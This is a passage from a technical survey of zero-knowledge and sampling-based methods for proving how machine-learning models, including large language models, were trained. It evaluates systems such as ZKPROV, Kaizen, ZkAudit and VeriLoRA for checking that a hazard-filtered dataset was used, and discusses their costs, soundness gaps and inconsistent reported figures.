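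The training proof uses commitments to the columns of the data table (all the incomes, all the credit limits), while the membership proof uses commitments to its rows. The protocol doesn't prove that the rows and columns hold the same numbers, so a dishonest company could train on one table and have the auditor check another. Sharma states as an assumption that they match and calls proving it the first priority for future work.

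The thesis measures the proof size and time needed to prove membership, and such measurements are rare. Each record adds 20 kilobytes to the proof and takes 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the dataset's size. For 15 billion documents, that would be 300 terabytes of proof and about 19,000 hours of computing. The time is manageable, but the proof is far too large without recursion. The tests used linear and logistic regressions with up to 23 features, and proving one training step took about 3 seconds.

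### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) set out to prove batches and updates together. Their system covers fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers instead of about a million.

Before training, the developer publishes three hashes. One is the root hash of the dataset, another fixes the starting weights, and the third fixes a manifest that lists the data sources, licences, preprocessing code, sampling method and training settings. The proof for each step shows that the examples in the batch belong to the dataset with that root hash, that the gradient and the update follow the manifest within a rounding tolerance, and that the step starts from the weights the previous step produced.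 The step proofs are then combined recursively into one proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop checks in 0.2 seconds.

The developer can use a public sampler, which lets anyone recompute the batches from a published seed, or a private one, which keeps the document numbers secret. With private sampling, the step proof shows only that the examples belong to the dataset. Private sampling raised the time per step from 16.8 to 17.9 seconds and made each step's proof 18 kilobytes longer. If the extra time occupied four GPUs for a batch of 64 examples, it would cost about $600,000 over 15.6 billion documents, nearly three times the estimate for Merkle paths and text hashing.

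A developer can keep sampling private and still prove limits on the mixture. Each example carries tags, and for each tag the proof counts the examples used in an epoch and checks that the total does not exceed a published ceiling. The claim about a hazard filter could also be stated this way. The developer would commit to the raw corpus, tag each document with the filter's decision, and set the ceiling for rejected documents at zero, so it would need no separate root for the retained corpus.

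However, the tags are only as reliable as whoever assigned them. The manifest contains a hash of the preprocessing code, but the system does not prove that this code ran, so the filter proof would have to supply the tags. The public sampler also reveals the hashes of the examples, and these hashes lack the random number that a hiding commitment needs.

The tolerance is a more serious weakness. Taken literally, the published condition accepts any new weight within a margin of the correct value, and the default margin is at least 0.003. AdamW, the optimiser in these tests, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, which in fine-tuning is often near 0.0001. A developer could then move every weight thirty times as far as an honest step would, in any direction, including the one that training on hidden data would produce. Akgül and colleagues report that altered learning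 rates made the proof fail at once, which seems inconsistent with so wide a margin unless the changes were large or the implementation is stricter than the description.

The experiments are inconclusive because the paper names neither the model nor the proof library, and its numbers conflict. A dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 gives 3,125 steps per epoch, but the reported epochs have 10,000. The published ceilings add up to 15,600 examples per epoch, so a run over the whole dataset would have exceeded them, yet the paper reports no violations. If each batch held 64 texts of 2,048 tokens, the prover handled about 2,000 tokens a second on each of four GPUs for the forward and backward passes, while FlashProve handles 111 a second on an H100 for the forward pass alone. A very small model might explain the difference. The protocol is a useful guide to what a developer should prove,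 but its timings are poor evidence of how much computation the proof would need.

Even a perfect implementation would start from a finished base model, so it could show that nobody added hazardous text during fine-tuning but would prove nothing about pretraining, where the hazard filter applies.

### ZKPROV

In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to avoid proving the training steps. In their setting, an authority such as a hospital signs a description of a dataset, including its root. A provider fine-tunes a model on the dataset and answers users' questions, attaching to each answer a proof that the model comes from the signed data.

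The proof covers four relations. First, the authority's signature on the description is valid. Second, the committed difference between the new and old weights is correct. Third, for each layer, the provider has correctly multiplied this difference by a pseudorandom vector derived from its commitments to the description and signature. Fourth, a hash binds the description, the question and the answer together.

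None of these relations involves a document, a batch or a gradient. Suppose fine-tuning on the signed data changes a layer's two weights from (3, 5) to (4, 9). The difference is (1, 4), and its product with the vector (2, 3) is 2 · 1 + 3 · 4 = 14. If the provider trains on other data and gets (7, 2), the difference is (4, −3) and the product is −1. The proof is valid in both cases, because the provider computes the product from its own weights and the verifier has no expected value to compare it with.

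Namazi and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the signed data, but their security proof does not establish this. It counts a proof as forged only if the authority never signed the description, so it does not rule out a provider that holds a genuine signature but ignores the dataset. Nothing ties the answer to the weights either, because the provider could compute the hash from any text it chose to return. If an auditor signed the root of a retained corpus, a developer could train on the raw corpus and still produce valid proofs.

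ZKPROV is fast because its proof leaves out the training. On a MacBook Air, proving took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, and checking took 0.43 and 1.06 seconds. A later version of the paper reports a total overhead of under 3.3 seconds for models with up to 8 billion parameters. These times do not grow with the dataset or the number of training steps because the proof contains neither.

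There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. The times for a second test, with 8 layers and one, two or three datasets, match those for the test with 8, 16 and 32 layers to the hundredth of a millisecond. A comparison with other systems gives ZKPROV's proving time as 122 seconds. The reported circuit for the second test has about 10,000 constraints for 800,000 parameters. Multiplying a parameter by a secret number takes at least one constraint, so the circuit apparently did not cover all the parameters.

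Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with a proof of training. The signature would then show that the authority had approved the dataset, and the proof of the gradient steps would have to show that the model learned from it.

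## Proving the gradient steps

A training step uses a batch to change the current weights slightly. In the worked example, the developer has 930,000 batch roots and a commitment to the final weights, and must prove that training on those batches produced those weights. Allen and colleagues consider proving training much harder than proving inference, because training takes far longer, each step depends on the one before, and much of the process is random.

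### What one step adds to a forward pass

A simple model has two weights, 3 and 1. It multiplies them by two inputs and adds the results, so for the inputs 1 and 2 it predicts 3 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 5. The correct answer in the training data is 4, so the error is 1. Training minimises a loss function, here half the square of the error, or 0.5.

The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. For this model it is the error times each input, or (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the optimiser subtracts 0.1 and 0.2 from the weights, leaving 2.9 and 0.8. The model now predicts 4.5, which is closer to 4.

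In a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The gradient for each token's score is the probability of that token, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. If softmax gives three tokens the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the second is correct, the gradients are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. The forward pass already produces these probabilities, so the prover only has to subtract and doesn't have to prove the logarithm. But it must prove an output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary, a layer the hazard classifier could leave out.

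Each matrix product in the forward pass then leads to two in the backward pass. If the forward pass computes Y = XW, and G holds the gradients for the entries of Y, the backward pass computes

gradients for W = XᵀG  and  gradients for X = GWᵀ.

The optimiser uses the first result to update the weights, and the layer below uses the second as its own G. Each product takes as many multiplications as the forward one. Sumcheck proves all three the same way. The transposed matrices (marked ᵀ) need no separate commitments, because transposing a matrix only swaps the row and column variables in its polynomial.

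The backward pass also multiplies each gradient by the derivative of the activation. ReLU's derivative is 0 or 1, while GELU and SwiGLU need further lookup tables. If a softmax row has outputs pᵢ with gradients gᵢ, the gradient of each score is pᵢ(gᵢ − Σpⱼgⱼ). Computing this takes only additions and multiplications, but the prover has to round the result for every pair of tokens in every attention head.

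The proof must show that each of these values was computed correctly from the ones it depends on. Sharma found a verifier for linear regression that did not check whether the error was the prediction minus the label, and added the missing check. Without that check, a dishonest trainer in the two-weight model could correctly prove the prediction of 5, claim an error of −10 instead of 1, and then correctly prove the gradient for that false error. The weights would move to 4 and 3, and the verifier would accept them.

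The last part of the step is the optimiser. The two-weight model used plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight. Apart from some small corrections, it computes

m = 0.9m + 0.1g

v = 0.999v + 0.001g²

w = w − η · m / √v

where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and the constants are typical values. Every weight therefore needs a square root and a division in every step. The prover can supply the answers and check them with range checks, as it does for normalisation.

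With four roundings per weight, the optimiser needs 1.6 trillion checks per step for the 405-billion-parameter model. This is a small share of the step's total because the optimiser runs once per batch, not once per token. Solberg's prover needed about 43 million lookups per token for a 32-billion-parameter model. Even at that rate, the forward pass for a batch of 16 million tokens would need about 700 trillion lookups.

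### Training with integers

Rounding matters more in training than in inference because weight updates are so small. Suppose the prover represents numbers as integers with a scale of 4,096. A gradient of 0.01 becomes 41, and multiplying it by a learning rate of 0.01 gives 0.41, which rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. With a scale of 32,768, the same update is 3.3 and rounds to 3.

ZkAudit, a system for proving training and then answering audit questions, rounds to the nearest integer instead of discarding the fraction, which improved accuracy by up to 11 per cent. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also let the trainer choose the scale, which sets the precision. Each extra bit of precision doubles the size of the lookup tables, and the time to prove one training step on one image rose from 47.5 seconds at a scale of 4,096 to 328.3 seconds at 32,768.

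Softmax needed a separate correction for rounding. Suppose two exponentials are 0.5 and 1, so the softmax outputs should be one-third and two-thirds. With a scale of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000. Dividing each by their sum of 1,500 and rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1, which loses nearly all the information. Dividing the sum by the scale first gives 2 after rounding, and the outputs become 250 and 500, which are a quarter too low. ZkAudit multiplies the exponentials by 1,000 a second time before dividing by their original sum, which gives 333 and 667.

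Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) warn in *ZKBoost* that using integers also gives a dishonest prover a way to cheat. To divide 37 by 10 on the 97-hour clock, an honest prover supplies a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 7. But a quotient of 13 and a remainder of 4 also pass, because 13 × 10 + 4 = 134, which is the same hour as 37. A range check on the remainder alone would miss this, so the quotient needs one too. A prover who could exploit such an overflow in the optimiser could change a weight to almost any value.

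As with the filter, the developer has to run the integer version that it will prove, so it has to plan for the proof before training. A floating-point run would have different weights from the first step. Melissaris and colleagues' integer version of XGBoost, a method that trains decision trees, stayed within 1 per cent of the ordinary version's accuracy. ZkAudit reports little or no loss for small image models and recommender systems. Neither result shows whether a language model with 405 billion parameters would train equally well over 930,000 steps of integer rounding.

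### Linking the steps

Each step's proof makes three values public: a commitment to the state before the step, the root of the batch, and a commitment to the state after the step. The verifier checks that each step starts from the commitment the previous step ended with. Without this check, the developer could prove 930,000 correct steps from unrelated runs, and the last step could start from weights trained on the raw corpus.

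The state has to include AdamW's running averages as well as the weights. If the developer could start a step with a false value of m, it could push the weights in any direction while computing the gradient correctly.

Recursion keeps the final proof short. The prover can extend a single proof after every step, showing that the new step is correct and that the previous proof was valid, without fixing the number of steps in advance. Alternatively, it can prove each step separately and combine the proofs in pairs, as for the filter. Combining the proofs for 930,000 steps this way takes 20 rounds. Training has to go in order, but many machines can prove different steps at once if they have the state at the start of each.

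At 12 bytes for each weight and its two averages, one state of the 405-billion-parameter model takes up 4.9 terabytes, and saving every state from the run would take 4.5 exabytes. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and rerun the steps between them. With integer arithmetic, the rerun would produce exactly the same states.

Committing to each new state could also be expensive. At the rate Liang and colleagues measured, committing to 1.2 trillion numbers takes 42 to 48 hours per step. At $2 an hour, this comes to $78 million to $89 million over the run, nearly as much as the training itself, and that excludes the cost of proving the multiplications. Hash-based commitments are much faster than the elliptic-curve commitments that Liang and colleagues use. At the speed of Solberg's prover, they would cost at most $420,000 for the run.

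A long chain weakens soundness only slightly. If each false step has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing, the chance that any of a million false steps passes is at most about 1 in 2¹⁰⁸. Adding 20 bits of security to each step brings this back to about 1 in 2¹²⁸. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state a rule that multiplies the required bits by the number of hashes and proofs, which is far stricter than necessary.

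### From logistic regression to image networks

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined what such a proof should guarantee and built one for logistic regression. This model has one weight per input and applies a sigmoid to the weighted sum, so it has no layers for a gradient to pass through. The training data was 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, 4 gigabytes in total. Preparation, which depended on the data but not on the model, took close to an hour. Proving then took under 10 minutes, and checking took under half a minute. Liang and colleagues give the proof's size as 350 megabytes.

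Garg and colleagues combined SNARKs with MPC-in-the-head to keep the prover's work manageable. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover simulates several parties computing the result together and lets the verifier inspect some of them. The prover can stream the data through memory, so it doesn't need to hold the whole computation at once.

Neural networks need a proof of the activation in both directions. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, found an efficient one for ReLU. For each input Z, the prover commits to its absolute value Z′ and a bit S, which is 1 if Z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then cover both passes:

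- Z = Z′(2S − 1) ties the two new values to the input.
- A = Z′S gives the output of the forward pass.
- G_Z = G_A · S gives the gradient that the backward pass sends on.

If Z is −3, then Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so the output and the gradient are both 0. The verifier multiplies the second equation by a random number r and the third by r², then checks the sum of all three. The prover also has to show that Z′ is not negative, because otherwise it could set S to 1 and Z′ to −3. The backward pass adds only one multiplication, because it reuses the bit from the forward pass. This shortcut would not work for GELU, whose derivative takes many values.

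In zkDL, the prover commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU, so the proofs for different layers and training steps don't have to follow the order of the computation. The prover can stack the same operation from every layer and step and prove them together. For 1,024 matrix products of the same shape, one sumcheck with ten extra rounds replaces 1,024 separate sumchecks. Stacking 100 tensors also makes the commitments about a tenth the size of separate commitments to each tensor.

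zkDL took less than a second on a GPU to prove each training step of an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 64 small photographs. But the prover needs all the stacked values to make the proof, so a long training run would have to be split into many stacks, each with its own proof.

Kaizen uses recursion to handle long runs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) used it to prove the training of VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, in batches of 16. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and the verifier checks it in 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset. The prover needs about 15 minutes per step. It is 24 times as fast as a prover using general-purpose recursive proofs and has a 27th of the memory overhead.

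Proving a run of 100,000 steps with Kaizen would take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years on one machine. Liang and colleagues list another 218 seconds per step for commitments, which would raise this to three and a half years. At $2 an hour, the 25,000 hours would cost $50,000. The run would cover 1.6 million images, or 32 passes through a set of 50,000, with a network a fortieth the size of the hazard classifier. The extended version of the paper also tests a tree of recursive proofs. If 100 machines could share the work evenly this way, the proof would be ready in about ten days, but the total machine time would be the same.

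The worked example has 930,000 steps, and Kaizen would take 27 years to prove that many even for VGG-11. The example's model has 40,000 times as many parameters as VGG-11, and each batch has 16 million tokens instead of 16 images.

zkDL's time per image is thousands of times shorter than Kaizen's, but the two are not directly comparable. VGG-11 is a convolutional network, which applies each weight at many places in an image, and zkDL does not fold its steps into one recursive proof. The gap does suggest that a faster prover could shorten Kaizen's three years considerably.

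### Auditing the data behind a proved run

Proving the gradient steps shows that the model was trained on a committed dataset, but not that the dataset is clean. ZkAudit is the closest prototype to a proof of filtering because it covers both the training and the data.

The trainer first publishes a commitment to each item of data and takes the training order from a public source of randomness. It then proves that it performed gradient descent correctly, one batch at a time, starting from random weights or a public model, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. If some layers stay frozen, it proves only their forward pass. Afterwards, anyone can propose an audit function F, which takes the data and the weights as input. The trainer runs F privately, publishes the result and proves that it used the committed data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest using these audits to check for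 copyrighted works in the training set or for posts that a social network has suppressed.

For a hazard filter, F would apply the filter to every document and count the rejections. A count of zero would prove that the developer trained only on documents the filter accepts. This version of the claim doesn't need a root for the raw corpus, but without one the developer could not prove how much it had removed.

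Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on a small recommender system and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters. They report that an audit can cost as little as $10 for the recommender and $108 for the classifier. At 47.5 seconds per image, proving training on 100,000 images one after another would take 55 days, or more than a year at the finest scale.

ZkAudit has no recursion, so the verifier has to check every proof. This is a small problem, because each proof takes about 10 milliseconds to check, and checking 100,000 would take about 17 minutes. Each proof occupies 9 kilobytes, according to Liang and colleagues. At this scale, reducing the prover's work matters much more than reducing the size of the proofs.

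### One fine-tuning step of a large language model

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, presented in February 2026) handles the largest model in this line of work, with 13 billion parameters, but proves only a fine-tuning step. It uses LoRA, which trains only thin adapter matrices on top of a frozen model. VeriLoRA extends zkLLM's lookup arguments from inference to gradients, with separate protocols for softmax, SwiGLU, element-wise products and transposes.

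On one A100, proving a step on a single text took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for OPT-13B. The forward and backward passes each took about half the time. Updating the adapters took a fraction of a second, because there were few weights to change and the proved update used only matrix additions and multiplications, without AdamW's division and square root. Commitments took another 554 seconds for OPT-13B and occupied 233 megabytes. Checking the proof took under 4 seconds.

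LoRA avoids two of the heaviest parts of proving pretraining. The backward pass still has to compute GWᵀ to carry the gradient through a frozen matrix W, but it doesn't need the weight gradient XᵀG, because W will not change. The developer can also commit to the frozen weights once and reuse that commitment in every step, whereas in pretraining every weight changes at each step.

On the 3-billion-parameter model, an ordinary fine-tuning step took 0.89 seconds, and proving it with VeriLoRA took 137 times as long, or 312 times with the commitments. Liao and colleagues describe the slowdown as about three orders of magnitude, which is more than these figures imply. The ratios understate the overhead, though, because training on one text at a time leaves much of a GPU idle. Even at 137 times, proving the $100 million training run would cost $13.7 billion.

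VeriLoRA's protocol draws text from the training data before the phases it proves. A developer would have to add a proof that the text belonged to the retained corpus, like the one in Akgül and colleagues' design for fine-tuning.

| System | Model and data | Proving time | Size | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 262,144 records | Under 10 minutes for the run, after an hour of preparation | 350 MB | Training by gradient descent |
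| zkDL, Sun and colleagues | 8 layers, 10 million parameters, 64 images per step | Under 1 second per step | – | Stacked steps of a ReLU network |
| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, 16 images per step | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB for any number of steps | A chain of steps in one proof |
| ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | 47.5 to 328.3 seconds per image | 9 kB per proof | The steps, then an audit function over the same data |
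| VeriLoRA, Liao and colleagues | OPT-13B with LoRA, one text | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | One fine-tuning step |
| Sharma | Linear and logistic regression, up to 23 features | About 3 seconds per step | 80 KB per step | The steps, and whether each record is in a committed set |

### Proving the result instead of the steps

The prover's work in all these systems grows with the number of training steps. A proof about only the finished model would avoid this, if the model contained enough evidence of how it was trained.

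ZKBoost proves that an XGBoost model was trained correctly by checking the finished model. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. ZKBoost sends every training record through the finished trees, rebuilds the statistics XGBoost used to choose each split, and checks that each split was the best available. This works because the data and the settings determine the right tree at each stage. Since the trees are already built, the prover can check them all in parallel instead of growing them one after another. On a simpler kind of tree model, ZKBoost was three to six times as fast as Sparrow, an earlier system.

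*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models with a convex loss. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl, so it is at its lowest wherever its slope is zero. The paper's method proves that the weights lie within a small distance of the optimal weights for the committed dataset.

A prover could use the gradient to bound the distance between the trained weights and the lowest point of the loss. For example, if the loss is (w − 3)², the gradient at w = 3.01 is 0.02. The gradient changes by 2 for each unit of w, so the lowest point is at most 0.01 away. The prover therefore needs only one gradient over the whole dataset, no matter how many steps the developer took.

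Tan and colleagues had another reason to avoid proving the steps. A trainer who picks the random seed can try many seeds, keep the one that biases the model most, and still prove that the algorithm was run correctly. Proving instead that the model is close to the optimum limits how much the choice of seed can affect it. This also limits the effect of any secret data, which could not have moved the weights further from the optimum than the proved distance.

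The method covers linear and logistic regression but not neural networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, gives a different set of weights with the same loss, so a network has no single best set of weights to measure distance from. Developers of large language models also stop training while the loss is still falling, so the final weights may not be close to any minimum.

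*zkLLMPoT*, Liang and colleagues' system from October 2026, works for language models but proves much less. The auditor first chooses how to score the model, usually by its loss, and sets the range of scores it will accept. The developer then fixes the circuit and commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this commitment, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer proves the committed model's score on those texts.

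This requires only a forward pass, so the work does not depend on the number of training steps. If the trend in Liang and colleagues' benchmarks continued to 405 billion parameters, proving the loss on a 512-token text would take about ten minutes on one GPU. Testing 1,000 texts would cost about $350, plus a one-time 14 to 16 hours of GPU time to commit to the weights.

zkLLMPoT proves a model's score on an auditor's texts, so despite its title it is not a proof of training in Garg and colleagues' sense. The public statement contains the architecture, the scoring rule, the auditor's texts, the score and the commitment to the weights. The training data is neither a public nor a secret input to the proof. If one developer trains on the retained corpus and another on the raw corpus, and both models have a loss of 2.1 on the auditor's texts, both developers can produce a valid proof, as could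 a developer that copied the weights from someone else.

An auditor could still learn something by checking the model's loss on hazardous texts. Liang and colleagues point out that an unusually low loss on a text is a common sign that a model has memorised it. They also cite results in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, much more than the rounding error in the proof. A low loss on a set of virology protocols would therefore cast doubt on a developer's claim to have filtered them out, although the model might have learned the same material from documents that the filter accepted.

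A high loss is weaker evidence. A developer could train on the protocols and then fine-tune the model to predict them badly, and the proof of high loss would still be valid. A little further training might then restore the knowledge, just as it might undo other safeguards added after pretraining.

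## Checking sampled steps of a frontier training run

Checking a random sample of gradient steps takes less computation than proving every step. An auditor picks the sample after the developer has committed to all the steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published such a design in June 2026. It covers the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It checks the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform, so the developer wouldn't have to train with integers.

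### Records made before and during training

Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the root of the dataset, the root of the starting weights and a training specification. The specification lists every operation in a training step, including the matrix sizes, the order of additions, the optimiser, the random seeds and how the GPUs divide the work. The specification stays secret, and the auditor can infer little more than the number of layers and the rough size of the model. One public checking program works for every model and reads the specification as part of the witness. This would answer Balan and colleagues' objection that a circuit exposes the model's architecture.

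A "genesis proof" then ties the specification to real hardware. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them from the starting weights and proves that the step followed the specification.

During training, the GPUs hash six tensors (blocks of numbers) in every layer at every step: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values, and the output of attention. The developer publishes the roots in a chain where each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so the developer cannot change an old entry unnoticed.

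All these hashes come from the developer, who could publish a consistent set for a computation that its training cluster never performed. The design therefore adds an independent record of the data sent between machines. In the stronger version, the auditor installs a passive tap on the network cables to hash the traffic. In the weaker version, programmable network cards with signed firmware do the hashing, and the auditor has to trust the firmware and the supply chain. When a layer's output travels between machines, the developer's record of the tensor and the tap's record of the message must agree.

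The tap does not capture traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. Matching its record to particular tensors is also unsolved, because NVIDIA's communication library splits and combines the data in ways that depend on its settings.

The tap hashes its record with SHA-256, which chips compute quickly. The GPUs hash theirs with Poseidon, which takes about a hundredth as many constraints to prove as SHA-256, though a16z crypto distrusts it.

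### Answering a challenge

The auditor commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after signing the end of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries to check.

Suppose the seed selects step 400,000, a feed-forward matrix product in layer 7, and the entry in row 12 and column 5 of the result. The developer loads the weights from that step, reruns the step on GPUs, and supplies row 12 of the input, column 5 of the weights and that entry. A program inside a zkVM checks that these values match the published roots. It then recomputes the entry, multiplication by multiplication, and compares it with the supplied value. If the entry also crossed the network, the program checks it against the tap's record.

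The zkVM does not rerun the whole step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a precompile that avoids emulating floating-point arithmetic in software and needs about 90 constraints for each multiply-add. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, which are all integers, and enforces the rounding rules of the floating-point standard. The proof is therefore about the GPU's own rounded result, even though the proof system works in a finite field.

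The auditor samples 4,605 entries from each matrix product. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or less than 1 in 10²⁰.

### Why rounding breaks Freivalds' check

Freivalds' check would cover the whole product with much less work than recomputing it, but it rejects honestly computed floating-point results. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant decimal digits, A is the row (1, 1) and B is the column (1.3, 9.1). The exact product is 10.4, which the computer rounds to C = 10.

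B has only one column, so the random vector r is a single number, say 3. Then Cr is 30. On the other side, Br has the entries 3.9 and 27.3, and the second rounds to 27. Adding 3.9 and 27 gives 30.9, which rounds to 31. The two sides differ even though the computer followed its rules exactly.

Doing the test in exact arithmetic doesn't help because C is already rounded, so A(Br) would be 31.2 and Cr would still be 30. The integer systems, such as zkLLM, avoid the problem because they round only once, after an exact sum. A GPU rounds repeatedly while it computes a long sum, and a proof of its result has to account for each rounding.

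### Why every addition needs a fixed order

Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of addition. With two significant digits, 10 + 0.4 rounds to 10, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 10. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 10 + 0.8 rounds to 11.

A GPU divides a long sum among many threads and may add their partial results in whatever order they finish. Two runs of the same step can therefore produce slightly different numbers. Even a difference in the last bit changes the hash, so an honest developer who reran a step to answer a challenge could fail the check. The design therefore requires bit-exact determinism, meaning that rerunning a step gives exactly the same bits.

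Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using eight H100s. It was 1.6 per cent for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent for 4,096 and 8.2 per cent for 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of attention. The worked example also uses sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the highest figure is the closest match.

These measurements cover only one way of dividing the work, in which each GPU stores a share of the weights and processes its own part of the batch. Frontier runs usually also split individual matrix products among the GPUs in one machine. The fastest way to add up the pieces is not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes, and the deterministic alternatives lose 64 or 89 per cent of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better alternative could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time per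 step. They argue that the effect will probably be small, because GPUs can calculate while they communicate, but they have not tested this.

Determinism doesn't prevent hardware faults. The paper cites a rate of one silent error every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would mean 300 to 3,000 errors in a run the size of Meta's. A rerun would not reproduce these errors, and the auditor could not tell a single fault from tampering.

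### Approximate sumcheck

A verifier could instead accept results that are close enough. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of sumcheck that does this. In each round the verifier compares two numbers and allows a difference of up to δ. If the prover's original claim is wrong by an amount Δ much larger than δ, the verifier will very probably reject it. Both sides can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

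Applied to training, this might replace the 4,605 sampled entries with one check of the whole matrix product. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think such an algebraic check could cut the largest part of the proof by a factor of 10 to 100.

A cheating prover can exploit the tolerance. In ordinary sumcheck, a false claim stays false unless the prover is lucky in some round, but in the approximate version the prover can shrink its error a little in each round until it falls below δ. Bitan and colleagues' guarantee that the verifier rejects at least half the time therefore applies only if the original error exceeds the arithmetic error by a factor of about 2^O(vd) · vd, where v is the number of variables and d is the degree of the polynomial.

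For a matrix product with a shared dimension of 16,384, v is 14 and d is 2. If the exponent were exactly vd, or 28, the factor would be about 7.5 billion. A 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to about one part in 17 million, so the guarantee would allow errors larger than the values themselves. This calculation is rough because the theorem does not specify the constant in the exponent, but it suggests that large matrix products need a tighter bound. Using more digits in the check would not solve the problem, because the GPU's output is already rounded.

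Making the proof non-interactive weakens it further, because a prover who derives the challenges by hashing can retry each round and keep the challenge that shrinks its error most. Bitan and colleagues leave using their protocol in larger proof systems to future work. A proof of training would also need polynomial commitments that tolerate small errors.

Freivalds' check would work unchanged if training used 8-bit integers and exact 32-bit sums. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that no frontier model currently uses such arithmetic for all of its pretraining.

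### Measurements and estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the same model and prices as the worked example: Llama 3.1 405B, $100 million for training, and $2 per GPU-hour. Most of their figures are estimates.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from determinism | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Slowdown from hashing tensors | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program |
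| Constraints per multiply-add | About 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50–150 |
| Proving speed | 1 million constraints a second per GPU | Assumption |
| Constraints to check one training step | 2.6 × 10¹³ | Calculated from the estimates |
| Time and cost to check one step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, $14,000 | Calculated from the estimates |
| All challenges in a run | $326,000 | Calculated for an illustrative mix |
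| Total overhead | 2–10% of training | Sum of the measurement and the estimates |

The illustrative mix is 10,000 checks of single operations at $12 each, 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass at $60 each, 100 checks of six consecutive layers at $360 each, and 10 checks of full steps. The assumed proving speed is plausible because it is close to ZKsync's measurement of RISC Zero on an H100, if proving a constraint takes as much work as proving a cycle.

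The estimate for a full step is much less convincing, because it assumes only 2,048 tokens. A batch in the worked example has 16.8 million, or 8,192 times as many. This makes little difference to the forward pass, where the auditor samples a fixed number of entries and each is a sum over the width of a layer. But each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over every token in the batch. Checking 4,605 entries for seven weight matrices in each of 126 layers therefore takes

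7 × 126 × 4,605 × 16.8 million × 90 ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁵ constraints,

which is more than 200 times the published figure for the whole step. At the assumed speed, one check would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about 70 days and cost $3.4 million.

The developer could avoid this by committing separately to the gradient from each group of 2,048 tokens, so the auditor could sample groups as well as steps. One check would then cost roughly $14,000 again, but it would cover only one of the 8,192 groups in the batch and could easily miss a hazardous document in another.

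Simply rerunning a full step costs about $110. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a rival design that also combines network taps with random samples from committed records. It would check this evidence by rerunning computations in air-gapped environments, or with zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state that sampling reduces the number of constraints about 82,000-fold, but their totals, 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints without sampling and 2.6 × 10¹³ with it, give a reduction of about 210,000-fold. The matrix sizes they list imply only 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints without sampling, which would make the reduction about 8,500-fold. These inconsistencies don't affect the price of a check, because the sampled total follows from the listed sizes.

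The 10²⁰ figure doesn't apply to attention either. Checking one attention output means recomputing attention over the whole sequence, so the auditor samples only 500 entries. If 1 per cent of all the entries are wrong, there is a 0.7 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the wrong ones.

The budget also understates the storage needed. It allows 81 terabytes for the weights from the last 100 steps. At the scale of Meta's run, a step takes about seven seconds, so those weights cover only 12 minutes of training, and the budget leaves out the optimiser's running averages. To answer a challenge made after that, the developer would have to reconstruct the state exactly from checkpoints.

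### Unfinished parts of the design

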